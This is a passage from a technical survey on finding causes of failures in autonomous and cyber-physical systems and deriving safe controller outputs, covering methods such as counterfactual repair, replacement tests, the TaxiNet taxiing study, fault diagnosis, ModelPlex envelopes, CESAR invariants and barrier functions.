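A cause that covers 61% of the table gives an engineer little idea of where the controller went wrong. It also cannot be minimal. A run of fewer than 110 steps uses at most 110 entries, so at least 43 of the changed entries could have been restored without affecting the repaired run. The published algorithm goes through the entries only once, so it can keep a change that becomes unnecessary when later reversals alter the car's route. Lu and colleagues' proof of minimality relies on the claim that random sampling would already have found any smaller repair, but the sampling stops at the first table that works,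 which may not be close to the smallest.

The repair also applies to only one starting state, and Lu and colleagues note that the car may still miss its goal from others. Their method requires a deterministic simulator, where one run shows whether a table works. With random wind or sensor noise, each table would need many runs, which would give a failure rate instead of a yes or no.

The mountain car's property also makes the test less informative about safety. A controller that does nothing never reaches the hilltop, so every successful table has to drive the car reasonably well. But a table that always brakes satisfies a property such as "never touch the obstacle", and random sampling readily finds tables that brake too early.

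### Searching recorded runs

Simulating thousands of replacement tables can take hours. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, instead search for causes in a collection of runs that engineers have already recorded. They translate the definition into three conditions on the collection:

- There is a run in which the suspected cause occurs and the failure follows.
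- There is a different run with neither the cause nor the failure.
- In every run that matches the failed one in the relevant variables, the failure follows if the cause occurs.

An SMT solver, the kind of program Mosaic uses to remove spurious regions, can search for a cause that satisfies these conditions. The search becomes very slow with thousands of runs, so Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour borrow the idea of abstraction refinement from model checking. Two suitable runs are enough to satisfy the conditions that begin "there is", so their algorithm starts with a small sample of runs and adds more only if it finds no such pair.

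The algorithm checks the condition about every run on a coarser model that merges similar states, and it refines this model whenever a violation proves spurious. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour prove that any cause the algorithm reports satisfies the conditions in the full collection, but the algorithm may run forever without reporting one.

The experiments covered the mountain car with 47 neural networks, a simulated lunar lander with more than 570, and an F-16 autopilot that contains no learned component. Between 11% and 33% of the collected runs were successful, depending on the task. For the lander, the fastest version processed 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds. Without abstraction, the solver exceeded its 20-minute limit at 20,000 runs, and an ordinary data search exceeded it at 55,000. On 1,000 mountain-car runs, the algorithm took about a tenth of a second when it started with 10% of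 them and a full second when it started with 1%.

The causes are easy to understand. In one mountain-car failure, the controller accelerated right at the first step, while a successful run from the same state first accelerated left. In the lander example, two craft drifted to the same position left of the pad. One fired its left engine and landed on the pad, while the other fired its main engine and missed.

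However, the comparison run often comes from a different network, which also makes different decisions later. So although that controller succeeded after accelerating to the left, the failed controller might not have succeeded if only its first command had changed.

The F-16 example has a similar weakness. Two aircraft begin a climb at the same height and speed. In the failed run, the autopilot opens the throttle to 64% and then fully, pulls up steeply, and overcorrects until the wing's angle to the airflow passes its limit. In the successful run, it leaves the throttle closed for the first two steps and pulls up more gently. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour name the first decision as the actual cause, but the two runs differ even more in the second decision. To separate the effects of the two decisions, an engineer would have to change the first throttle setting and let the same autopilot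 continue from there.

The method's third condition covers only recorded runs, so a new run could reverse its conclusion. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour also leave out AC3, so a reported cause may include irrelevant facts. They describe their causes as the earliest bad decisions, but in the braking-car example the earliest decision that affects the outcome is the harmless one at 29 m.

### Changing the test inputs

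Several papers from 2026 describe methods that change a system's surroundings but not its controller. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, a debugging tool that takes a failed test and looks for a small change to the inputs that would have made the system pass. The inputs are signals over time, such as throttle and brake positions, and DeCaF represents each by its values at a few evenly spaced times.

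Ghazal and colleagues first search for low robustness to generate passing and failing tests. From these they train a model, such as a decision tree, to predict whether a test will pass. They then use the model to propose changes to a failed test, and test the counterfactual by running the changed test in the simulator. They call the trained model causal, but explain that it captures correlations and serves only to guide the search.

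In one example, a car's engine exceeded 4,750 revolutions per minute. DeCaF prevented this by changing two of the seven throttle values and one of the three brake values. It then turned the successful changes into a readable condition that limits the throttle during two periods and requires firm braking during another. Such a condition summarises the repairs DeCaF found, but does not prove that every test within those limits will pass.

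Ghazal and colleagues tested DeCaF on 402 failed tests from three simulated vehicle systems. The best combination, a decision tree with the nearest passing tests as its proposed changes, repaired 82% of failures on average. Random changes repaired 55% with the same tree and 46% with a different prediction model.

They also tested whether the changes in successful repairs were necessary by restoring individual inputs to their old values and checking whether the failure returned. To test whether the changes were sufficient, they kept the changed values, randomised everything else 50 times and checked whether the repair still held. Random changes scored highest, at up to 0.89 for necessity and 0.99 for sufficiency, because they usually altered very little. A method can therefore precisely explain the failures it repairs while leaving about half of all failures unrepaired.

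### Sufficient and necessary explanations of a crash

Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, study a simulated car that a neural network steers between obstacles. Their explanations consist of obstacles. A *sufficient explanation* is a smallest possible group, in the sense that no member can be left out, that still produces the crash after the engineers remove all the other obstacles. Let u₀ be the empty track, and let O = 1 mean that the original failure occurs. A group S is then a sufficient explanation if it has no smaller part for which the same statement is true:

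(M, u₀) ⊨ [S ← 1] (O = 1)

Here S ← 1 means that the engineers put the obstacles in S back on the track.

Researchers had used this definition to find which pixels cause an image classifier's output, but applying it to a moving car required three adjustments. Elimelech and colleagues keep the track's shape fixed, because obstacle positions depend on it. They exclude obstacles that the car had not observed before it crashed. They also count a crash as the same failure only if the car hits the same obstacle, since removing one obstacle can send the car into another.

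Checking every group of obstacles is exact, but each extra obstacle doubles the number of simulations. The faster algorithm first removes random groups from the original scene and records which removals prevent the crash. It then gives each obstacle a *responsibility* score, equal to 1 divided by the size of the smallest of these crash-preventing groups that contains it. An obstacle scores ½ if removing it prevents the crash only when one other obstacle is also removed. The algorithm then adds obstacles to an empty track in order of their scores until the crash recurs, and searches within that group for a smaller one that still causes the crash.

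Elimelech and colleagues compared the algorithms on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives medians, and the faster algorithm used 200 random removals:

| Obstacles | Size of explanation | Simulations, exhaustive search | Simulations, faster algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The faster algorithm found explanations of the smallest size in every case, but it saved effort only in scenes with at least 12 obstacles. With 100 random removals, its scores were less reliable, and it needed 1,261 simulations for 15 obstacles, more than the exhaustive search. Without the final search for a smaller group, it finished much sooner but returned explanations two to three times as large.

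A sufficient explanation helps engineers reproduce a crash, but removing obstacles in that explanation may not prevent it. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues give an example in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (October 2026). Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause a particular crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. If engineers remove only obstacle 3, the car still crashes because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 remain, but it avoids the crash if they also remove obstacle 1.

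They call such a pair a *necessary explanation*. It starts from u₁, the original scene with all its obstacles, and is a group N with no smaller part for which this statement is true:

(M, u₁) ⊨ [N ← 0] (O = 0)

The braking car has the same structure. With a correct reading and a threshold of 20 m, the car stops safely. Either adding the 2 m error or lowering the threshold to 18 m is enough to cause the crash. Each change is therefore a sufficient explanation, while the necessary explanation contains both. An engineer who reverses only one change would see the same crash again.

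Yaacov and colleagues adapted the faster algorithm to find necessary explanations and tested it on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles in each scene. They did not let the algorithm remove the obstacle the car hit, since that would give a trivial answer. The algorithm needed fewer simulations than exhaustive search on every type of track, but the reduction varied widely. In one set of scenes it used 60 simulations instead of 264, and in another 324 instead of 340.

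They also compared three ways of finding a small change that avoids a crash, with 400 simulations for each. Their method uses a third of its simulations to find necessary explanations and the rest to try moving only the obstacles in those explanations. The other two methods were the version of DeCaF with the highest success rate and random changes to the whole scene.

In LiteRacer, the simpler simulator, the paper's method and random changes both avoided every crash, while DeCaF missed some. Because random changes did equally well, this result gives little evidence about the value of causal analysis. The methods differed more in MetaDrive, the more realistic simulator. None succeeded every time, but the method based on necessary explanations had the highest success rate in every group of scenes.

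Its changes were also smaller in almost every group. On one winding track with 19 obstacles, their average distance from the original scene was 0.34, compared with 0.62 for DeCaF and 1.43 for random changes. These averages cover only crashes that all three methods avoided. The method took about as long as random search, and DeCaF was slower. With smaller budgets, however, DeCaF's changes were about as close to the original scene.

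In this comparison, Yaacov and colleagues count a failure as avoided if the car no longer fails in the same way, so a run where it hits a different obstacle can count. Engineers who want a safe run have to require that the car completes the track.

Even with that stricter requirement, the explanation is about the scene rather than the car. Obstacles 1 and 3 explain the crash in Yaacov and colleagues' example, but a manufacturer cannot keep such obstacles off the road. Its engineers still have to find out which part of the car mishandles them.

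## Finding which component, assumption or specification is at fault

In a closed loop, each part of the system acts on the others' outputs, so every part contributes to a crash. Engineers who know which conditions lead to a crash still have to decide whether to retrain the network, rewrite the controller or correct something else.

### Replacement tests

The simplest way to find a faulty part is a *replacement test*. Engineers swap one component for an ideal version, leave everything else unchanged and rerun the scenario that failed. If the failure disappears, it depended on an error in that component. Perception is easy to replace in simulation, because the simulator stores the true distance to every object and can pass it straight to the controller.

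An ideal controller is harder to define. In the braking-car example, a controller that coasts only at readings above 20 m is perfect if the readings are exact. If they can be 2 m too high, the controller needs a threshold of 22 m. The engineers can't judge the controller until they decide how much perception error it should tolerate.

They should also repeat the test on many runs. This table uses the same spread of starting distances and reading errors as before:

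| Perception | Threshold | Runs that crash |
|---|---|---|
| Errors up to 2 m | 18 m | 20% |
| Exact | 18 m | 20% |
| Errors up to 2 m | 20 m | 5% |
| Exact | 20 m | none |
| Errors up to 2 m | 22 m | none |

In the run from 29 m, neither exact perception nor a threshold of 20 m prevented the crash by itself. Over many runs, the higher threshold prevents three-quarters of the crashes, while exact perception leaves the total unchanged. Exact perception prevents the crashes where a high reading made the car coast at 16 to 18 m, but it causes others because the car now always coasts between 18 and 20 m, where a low reading sometimes made it brake in time.

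Replacement tests don't always trace a failure to a single component. Sometimes the failure disappears only when the engineers replace two components together, as in the run from 29 m. In other cases, replacing either one is enough, so the engineers can choose the cheaper repair but have no grounds for blaming one over the other.

### Compositional falsification

Dreossi and colleagues replace the network as part of the search for failures. Their method, *compositional falsification*, analyses the network and the rest of the system separately and then combines the results. They search only the starting conditions from which the system is safe with a network that is always right but unsafe with one that is always wrong.

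The cars in their study started at up to 40 mph and up to 60 m from a stationary vehicle. A radar measured distances within 30 m, and the camera network mattered only beyond that range. To find the network's errors, they generated 1,000 pictures of a car on a desert road, varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. AlexNet, a widely used image classifier, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, between the lanes.

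They then paired such pictures with starting conditions where the network's errors could affect the outcome. Starting 40 m away at 25 mph, the system missed the car and hit it (robustness −24.60). Starting 45 m away at the same speed, it still avoided the car (robustness 7.67). To check that the missed detection affected the outcome, they took another collision case, starting 45 m away at 27 mph, and moved the car sideways in the picture until AlexNet recognised it. The robustness rose from −23.86 to 9.09.

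This approach requires a model that links each physical situation to the pictures the camera might take, and Dreossi and colleagues wrote that link by hand. It also requires a definition of "always wrong", which is straightforward for a network that answers yes or no but not for one that estimates a distance. A network that errs only some of the time could cause a crash that neither the always-right nor the always-wrong version causes, and the search would miss it. Engineers can avoid this by leaving out the always-wrong version and searching every starting situation that is safe with perfect perception, though this takes more computation.

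A confirmed failure may have more than one remedy. The collision at 25 mph happened only because the network missed a car and the controller relied on the camera at 40 m. A better network would have prevented it, and a longer-range radar might have too.

### The TaxiNet study

Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental system for taxiing aircraft, for a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and how far it is to the left or right of the runway's centre line. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering command. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line.

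In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) analysed TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that chooses test conditions, runs them in a simulator and records the robustness of each run. The Berkeley researchers on the team did not know at first which images Boeing had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at gaps in those images.

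They varied six conditions: the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. Each test ran for 30 seconds in the X-Plane flight simulator. The aircraft started up to 2,000 m along the runway, up to 8 m from the centre line and up to 30 degrees off course.

Boeing's requirement was unsuitable for these tests, because an aircraft that starts 8 m from the centre line violates it immediately, whatever the network does. Fremont and colleagues used a weaker property instead:

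F[0,10] G (offset ≤ 1.5 m)

The aircraft must come within 1.5 m of the centre line in the first ten seconds and stay there until the end of the test. The starting conditions were chosen so that this was always possible.

#### What caused the failures

TaxiNet satisfied the property in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. Many runs began well off course, so these figures don't measure how often the system fails on an ordinary trip along the runway.

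To find the causes, Fremont and colleagues plotted robustness against each condition. TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, which they attributed to dim light. It performed similarly from most starting points, but the plane veered off completely when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, and in the simulated images the crossing obscured both the centre line and the edge markings.

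The effect of clouds was harder to explain. TaxiNet performed much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky at 8 a.m., but better under the clouds at 2 p.m. It did very well at noon, so bright light could not be the problem. When the researchers compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. The shadow was much fainter under clouds.

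They tested this explanation by fixing the aircraft's starting position, clearing the sky and varying only the time of day, once with the simulator's shadows on and once with them off. Performance fluctuated strongly during the afternoon when shadows were on, and the fluctuations disappeared when they were off. This is stronger evidence than the plots because only the shadows differed between the two sets of runs. For the early morning and the runway crossing, they relied on the plots, the map and the images.

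Finally, they reran the failures with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft satisfied the property every time, so all the failures they had found depended on the network's errors. However, the reruns showed only that the controller worked in these cases when given exact estimates. A controller that tolerated larger errors might also have prevented some of the failures.

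#### What retraining changed

Fremont and colleagues then trained new networks on simulated images, with the same number of images and the same training settings as before:

| Training images | Satisfied the property | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

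Training on a wider range of conditions removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but not the failures at the crossing. For the last network in the table, the researchers raised the share of images from the 400 m stretch around the crossing from 20% to 50%. The aircraft then rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centre line. Along the rest of the runway, it did worse than with the other retrained networks.

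Correctly identifying where the network failed was not enough to repair it, and adding examples of known failures could make it worse. The researchers further trained the network that had reached an 82% success rate, using 20% more images. Its success rate rose to 85% with ordinary extra images, stayed at 82% with images from the conditions where VerifAI had found the most failures, and fell to 73% with extra images of the crossing alone.

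The best version still failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues considered clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system. They also noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

#### What later work added

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, later described how to use VerifAI's simulations to train a monitor that recognises dangerous conditions for TaxiNet while the aircraft is moving. The monitor uses conditions such as the weather and the time of day to predict whether the aircraft will soon stray too far, so that a human can take over in time. The researchers suggest not giving the monitor the camera images or the network's estimates, because these may be unreliable in the situations it has to detect.

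*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) studied a similar system at NASA with two different networks. One had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the line, and the other made substantial errors at larger distances on the opposite side. In full simulations, the aircraft tracked the line satisfactorily with either network because the controller tolerated their errors. An error that looks serious when the network is tested alone may therefore need no repair. He and Schumann also designed a switch that selects the network better suited to the current conditions, or a conventional fallback if neither is good enough.

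### Diagnosis from a model of possible faults

Replacement tests require a simulator and time to rerun failures. During operation, recovery software may have only a few sensor values and little time to respond. *Model-based diagnosis* uses such observations to infer which components could be broken. Engineers describe how each component behaves when it works, and add a variable that is true when the component is broken. A diagnosis is a smallest set of broken components that is consistent with the observations.

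Such a set can include faults that have nothing to do with the violation. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations*, present a method for removing them. In one of their examples, a switch controls three lights, and the property requires lights 1 and 2 to be on whenever the switch is on. The diagnosis depends on which lights are off:

| Observation | Faults that explain the violation |
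|---|---|
| Only light 1 is off | Light 1 |
| Lights 1 and 3 are off | Light 1 |
| Lights 1 and 2 are off | Light 1 or light 2 |
| All three lights are off, with the switch on | The switch, light 1 or light 2 |

Light 3 is also broken in the second row, but the property does not involve it. In the third row, lights 1 and 2 are both broken and either fault alone would violate the property, so the violation can't be attributed to just one of them. In the last row, the observations don't show which components are broken.

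To define an irrelevant fault, let SD be the model of the system, OBS the observations and Δ a set of faults consistent with both. Some of the faults in Δ are irrelevant if, after removing them, one can find a subset OBS′ of the observations such that:

- SD, OBS′ and the remaining faults are consistent with one another
- together they still imply that the system violates the property

The definition allows dropping observations because removing a fault may contradict them. For example, if light 3 works and has power, it cannot be off. The reasoning is counterfactual, as in Halpern and Pearl's definition, but only sets of faults can be causes.

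Bozzano and colleagues tested the method on models of household wiring and of power supplies with three to five generators. It removed irrelevant faults from 24–65% of the ordinary diagnoses for the wiring models and 76–80% of those for the generator models. Preparing a model took up to 21 minutes. After that, each diagnosis took at most about 0.04 seconds, which is fast enough to use during operation.

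The method is hard to apply to a learned component because nobody can write a short formula for its correct behaviour. Engineers could specify that the braking car's network may be wrong by at most 2 m, but the car couldn't check this while driving because it doesn't know the true distance. The current version of the method also describes a system at a single moment, so it cannot represent a crash that develops over several decisions.

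It also assumes that an extra fault can never make the system safe again. The braking car violates this assumption, because a fault that made every reading 5 m too low would make the car brake early enough to compensate for its 18 m threshold.

Bozzano and colleagues assume that a system with no faults always satisfies the property. If it doesn't, the only diagnosis is the empty set. The braking car's crash from 29 m would give this result, because the network and the controller both met their specifications. The engineers would then have to look for a mistake in the design, the configuration, the model of the environment or the property.

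### When every component meets its specification

A wrong setting can cause a crash even if every component works. The braking car can crash because its controller decides only once per second. If it decided every half second, the 18 m threshold would be safe. The car would then coast only 5 m between decisions. Since a reading above 18 m means a true distance of more than 16 m, the car would have at least 11 m left at the next decision and need only 10 m to stop.

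With the shorter interval, the car in the run from 29 m would make an extra decision at 14 m and stop with 4 m to spare. Engineers who replace only the network or the controller may never discover this, so they also need to vary settings such as timing, units and camera position.

In the TaxiNet study, Fremont and colleagues checked whether a difference in set-up had affected their results. The Berkeley researchers drew their first conclusions from Boeing's network, then trained their own version and repeated all the experiments. The results were qualitatively the same, and the percentages above come from the repeated experiments.

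Their simulator could also have misled them, because X-Plane seemed to show rain only at settings of about 25% or higher. A test at 10% would have been recorded as rainy although the network's input images showed a dry runway, so they left such settings out. More generally, the model of the surroundings may differ from the simulator or the real world, as it does in the highway study described later.

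An environment model can also include situations that no system could handle. In the simulations by Dreossi and colleagues, a car that started 4.88 m from the obstacle hit it at every speed from 4 to 40 mph, even with perfect perception. The car brakes at 5 m/s², so stopping from 40 mph takes 32 m, and no controller could have prevented that collision. Engineers can exclude such a start from the model only if they also show that the car never gets into that situation. Stopping from 4 mph, however, takes only about 0.3 m, so the fault behind the low-speed collisions is probably in the braking logic or the vehicle model.

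Sometimes the requirements themselves contradict one another. *Oracle-Guided Design and Analysis of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghosh, 2019) describes a method that tries to compute a controller from a set of requirements. If no controller can satisfy them all, the method finds a group of conflicting constraints, traces them to the requirements they came from and loosens those requirements until a solution exists.

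In one of Ghosh's examples, the requirements for a small drone became impossible to satisfy after 0.675 seconds. With the repaired requirements, the drone reached its goal, but only by crossing a boundary that the original requirements had forbidden it to cross. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the boundary protects, which an algorithm cannot determine from the formulas alone.

### Failures among language-model agents

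Developers face a similar problem when several language models, each with its own role and tools, work together on a task. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 such systems, and three experts marked the responsible agent and step in each. The experts looked for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, assuming that later steps would also adjust correctly. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels. When the researchers gave the same task to language models, the best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

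*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces how information and errors pass from step to step. On the same runs, it identified the agent at fault in up to 72.3% of cases and the step in up to 52.7%. On a newer collection, Who&When Pro, it found the step in up to 80.3% of runs. *ReCast* (2026) says that collection's 12,326 failures were made by inserting an error into successful runs, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that these insertions leave clues. For one text-game agent, choosing the last step that contained written reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time, and *DeFA*'s 80.3% figure includes runs of that agent. To judge whether a correction would have made the task succeed, *DeFA* has a language model read the record. It does not rerun the task, and it has no formal model of the agents from which to compute the correction's effect.

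## Working out which outputs are safe

Once engineers know which component to change, they have to decide which of its outputs to forbid. Forbidding only the output in the counterexample isn't enough. If the braking car's controller may no longer coast at a reading of 21 m, it could still coast at 20.9 m or 21.1 m and crash in the same way. Forbidding coasting altogether would prevent these crashes, but a car that starts 100 m from the obstacle would then brake at once and stop 90 m short of it.

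Engineers therefore work out an *allowed output set*, which contains the outputs the component may produce in a given state without endangering the safety property. For the braking car, the set always contains "brake", and engineers need to find the distances at which it also contains "coast".

### Why a safe output must also exist at the next step

An output is safe only if it causes no violation before the next decision and leads to a state where another safe output exists, and so on for as long as the system runs. Checking only for violations before the next decision would accept some unsafe outputs. The braking car's decision to coast at 19 m would pass that check because the car hits nothing in the next second, but after that second it can no longer stop in time.

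Engineers can avoid checking every future step by using an invariant. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, define a *controllable invariant* as a set of states I with two properties:

- every state in I satisfies the safety property
- in every state in I, at least one available command keeps the system inside I until the next decision

The allowed outputs are the commands that keep the system inside I. A system that starts in I and uses only these commands stays safe and always has at least one allowed command.

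For the braking car at 10 m/s, I contains every distance of at least 10 m. Coasting is safe only if it leaves the car in I, which gives the same 20 m limit as before.

The controller receives only a distance reading, which may be up to 2 m too high. If the reading is r, the true distance is at least r − 2, so the controller may coast only if r − 2 ≥ 20. This raises its threshold for coasting from 18 m to 22 m.

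Allowing for the uncertainty can make the car stop earlier. A reading can also be 2 m too low, so the car may now brake at a true distance of 24 m and stop 14 m short. With exact readings and a threshold of 20 m, it would never stop more than 10 m short.

This restriction changes only the controller, although the crash resulted from a perception error combined with a threshold that was too low. It works because the new threshold leaves room for the largest permitted error. The engineers could instead keep the old threshold and subtract 4 m from every reading, which would produce the same commands. They therefore need not apply the restriction where they found the fault. Both options, however, rely on the error staying within the 2 m limit. If the network reads 22.5 m when the obstacle is 19.5 m away, the car coasts and crashes.

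### Control envelopes and ModelPlex

Few systems are simple enough to work out by hand in this way. One alternative is to prove a control envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, the language that Teuber and colleagues use for cruise control. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) explains the procedure with a deliberately unrealistic car. The car moves along a line and must keep its position p above zero. Its controller chooses the velocity v, which takes effect immediately, and chooses again at least every T seconds.

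The envelope is a short program:

v := ∗; ?(p + Tv > 0)

The controller may pick any velocity, provided that p + Tv is positive. This expression is the car's position if it keeps that velocity for the full T seconds. The model of the car's movement is another program, in which t is a clock:

t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T}

Here p′ = v means that the position changes at rate v, and the condition t ≤ T hands control back after at most T seconds. The claim to prove is that p stays positive however many times the two programs run in turn:

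T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(envelope; movement)*] p > 0

The proof uses p > 0 as the invariant. The car moves at constant velocity between decisions. Its position is positive at the start and would be positive after T seconds, so it is positive at every moment in between. The controller therefore makes its next choice from a positive position, where v = 0 is always a safe option because it leaves the car where it is.

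An envelope describes many possible controllers, but engineers need to check the particular one they have built. *ModelPlex*, which Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, developed for this purpose, turns a proved envelope into a formula about the values before and after a decision. With a plus sign for the values after the decision, the formula for this car is:

p⁺ = p ∧ p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0

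The controller must leave the position unchanged, choose a permitted velocity and reset the clock. If the car is at 3 m and T is half a second, any velocity above −6 m/s is permitted.

Such a formula starts as the statement that some run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. A car's computer could not easily evaluate this statement during a drive, because the model contains loops, free choices and differential equations. ModelPlex uses a theorem prover to replace the statement with a plain arithmetic formula before the car sets off. The formula must imply the original statement, so the proof covers any decision that passes.

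Engineers might instead think of monitoring the safety property itself. Mitsch and Platzer show with a water tank why that would be too late. The tank has a level x, which must stay between 0 and a maximum m, and a controller that sets the inflow f at least every ε seconds. The invariant in this example is the same as the safety property, 0 ≤ x ≤ m, so an alarm that waits for either to fail goes off when the tank has already overflowed. The formula for the controller limits the flow in advance:

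−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

With room for half a litre and one second until the next decision, the controller may add at most half a litre per second.

The formula does not check whether the real tank behaves like the model, but ModelPlex can generate two further checks for this. One compares each new measurement with the level the model predicts, so it can detect a stuck valve only after the valve has affected the level. The other tests whether a decision would still be safe if the real flow differed from the chosen one by up to a stated amount.

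### Finding the envelope automatically

Engineers still have to find the envelope. Teuber and colleagues point out that engineers can reuse safe regions that control theorists have already published for problems such as aircraft collision avoidance. Kabra and colleagues built a tool, CESAR, that works out the conditions under which each command is safe. Engineers give it a model with the equations of motion, the possible commands and the safety property, leaving blanks for the conditions.

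In one of their examples, a train at position p and speed v must stop before point e, where its permission to travel ends. It can brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A, and it makes a decision at least every T seconds. CESAR finds the invariant

e − p > v²/(2B)

which says that the train can still stop in time. Braking is always safe inside it. The train may accelerate only if

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

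The first two terms on the right are the distance the train covers while accelerating for T seconds. The last is the distance it then needs to stop from its higher speed. Setting A to zero gives the limit for coasting, vT + v²/(2B). For a speed of 10 m/s, one second between decisions and braking at 5 m/s², this is 20 m, the same as the limit for the braking car. The train's distance to the end point must be strictly greater than the limit because, unlike the braking car, the train is not allowed to stop exactly at the end point.

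Kabra and colleagues treat the search for the largest invariant as a game between the controller and its environment. The largest invariant contains every state from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. Since this game has no time limit, CESAR solves easier versions in which the controller can use only simple strategies. Any invariant it finds this way is valid but may leave out some safe states.

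The simplest strategy is to repeat one command forever. This is enough for the train, because no strategy is safer than continuous braking. A robot that can move only left or down along a corridor with a bend needs more than one command, because in the horizontal part it must go left and then turn down before it reaches a dead end. If CESAR considers only single commands, it finds just the vertical part safe. Allowing one change of direction adds the horizontal part, as long as the corridor is wider than the distance the robot travels between decisions.

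The main obstacle for CESAR is the algebra needed to remove phrases such as "for all times up to T" from its formulas. The time this takes can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formulas. Simplifying them between steps makes the process much faster. One problem took 26 seconds with simplification and had not finished after 20 minutes without it.

### Barrier functions

Another way to describe a safe region is to draw a boundary and show that the system never crosses it outwards. A *barrier function* B assigns a number to every state x, with B = 0 on the boundary. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, use three conditions, where f(x) gives the direction and speed at which the state changes:

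- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

The expression in the last line is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. A run that began safely could become unsafe only by passing through B = 0 while B was rising, but B is always falling when it equals 0. This argument holds for any length of time and does not require solving the equations of motion.

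Tuncali and colleagues applied this to a car that a neural network steers along a straight path at constant speed. They simulated runs from random starting states and fitted a quadratic function that decreases along all of them. A solver then searched for a state where the function does not decrease. If it found one, they simulated a run from that state, added the results to the data and fitted the function again. Once the solver found no such state, they looked for a contour of the function that encloses all the starting states and no unsafe ones. They report that the method could handle controllers with a thousand neurons, though the car had only two state variables, its distance from the path and its angle to the path.

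Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, instead train two neural networks together, one as the controller and one as the barrier. The training penalises any sampled state that violates one of the three conditions. A solver must still check the result, because the conditions must also hold between the samples. For a similar path-following car, the controller had only five hidden neurons and the barrier only ten.

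Both methods prove that one particular controller is safe. To obtain an allowed output set, engineers leave the command u open and write the movement as f(x, u). At a boundary state, the allowed commands are those that satisfy

∇B(x) · f(x, u) < 0

At every point of the boundary, at least one command must do so, or the system could reach a point where it has no safe option. Control engineers call a function with this property a *control barrier function*. In practice, they usually also limit how fast B may rise as it approaches zero, so that the restriction sets in gradually.

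For the braking car at distance d and speed v, one possible choice is B = v²/8 − d. If the car slows down at rate a, then B changes at the rate

v × (1 − a/4)

Coasting (a = 0) makes B rise, while full braking (a = 5) makes it fall as long as the car is moving, so the car has to brake at the boundary. The exact stopping distance would give B = v²/10 − d, but full braking would then keep B constant at the boundary, where the third condition requires it to fall. Using 8 instead of 10 adds a small margin so that B does fall.

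This calculation assumes that the controller can react at any moment. If it decides only once a second, B must be at or below zero at the end of that second. A car coasting at 10 m/s needs 12.5 m left after one second, so it may coast only if it has at least 22.5 m at the start. The true limit is 20 m, and the 2.5 m difference comes entirely from the choice of B.

### Backward reachable sets

Engineers can also start from the unsafe states and work backwards. Let U₀ be the set of unsafe states. The next set adds every state from which all commands lead into the previous one:

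Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ ∪ {s : next(s, u) ∈ Uₖ for every command u}

The calculation ends when a step adds nothing new. The states outside the final set form the largest controllable invariant.

The braking car takes two seconds to stop from 10 m/s, covering 7.5 m in the first and 2.5 m in the second. U₀ contains every position past the obstacle. For a car at 10 m/s, U₁ adds distances below 7.5 m, where it hits the obstacle within a second whatever it does. U₂ extends this to 10 m, because a car that brakes from 9 m avoids the obstacle in the first second but hits it in the next. Another step adds nothing. The car may therefore coast only if it will have at least 10 m left afterwards, which again gives a minimum distance of 20 m before coasting.

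The result is exact if the model has a finite number of states. For continuous quantities, engineers usually divide the state space into cells, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 intervals per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion.

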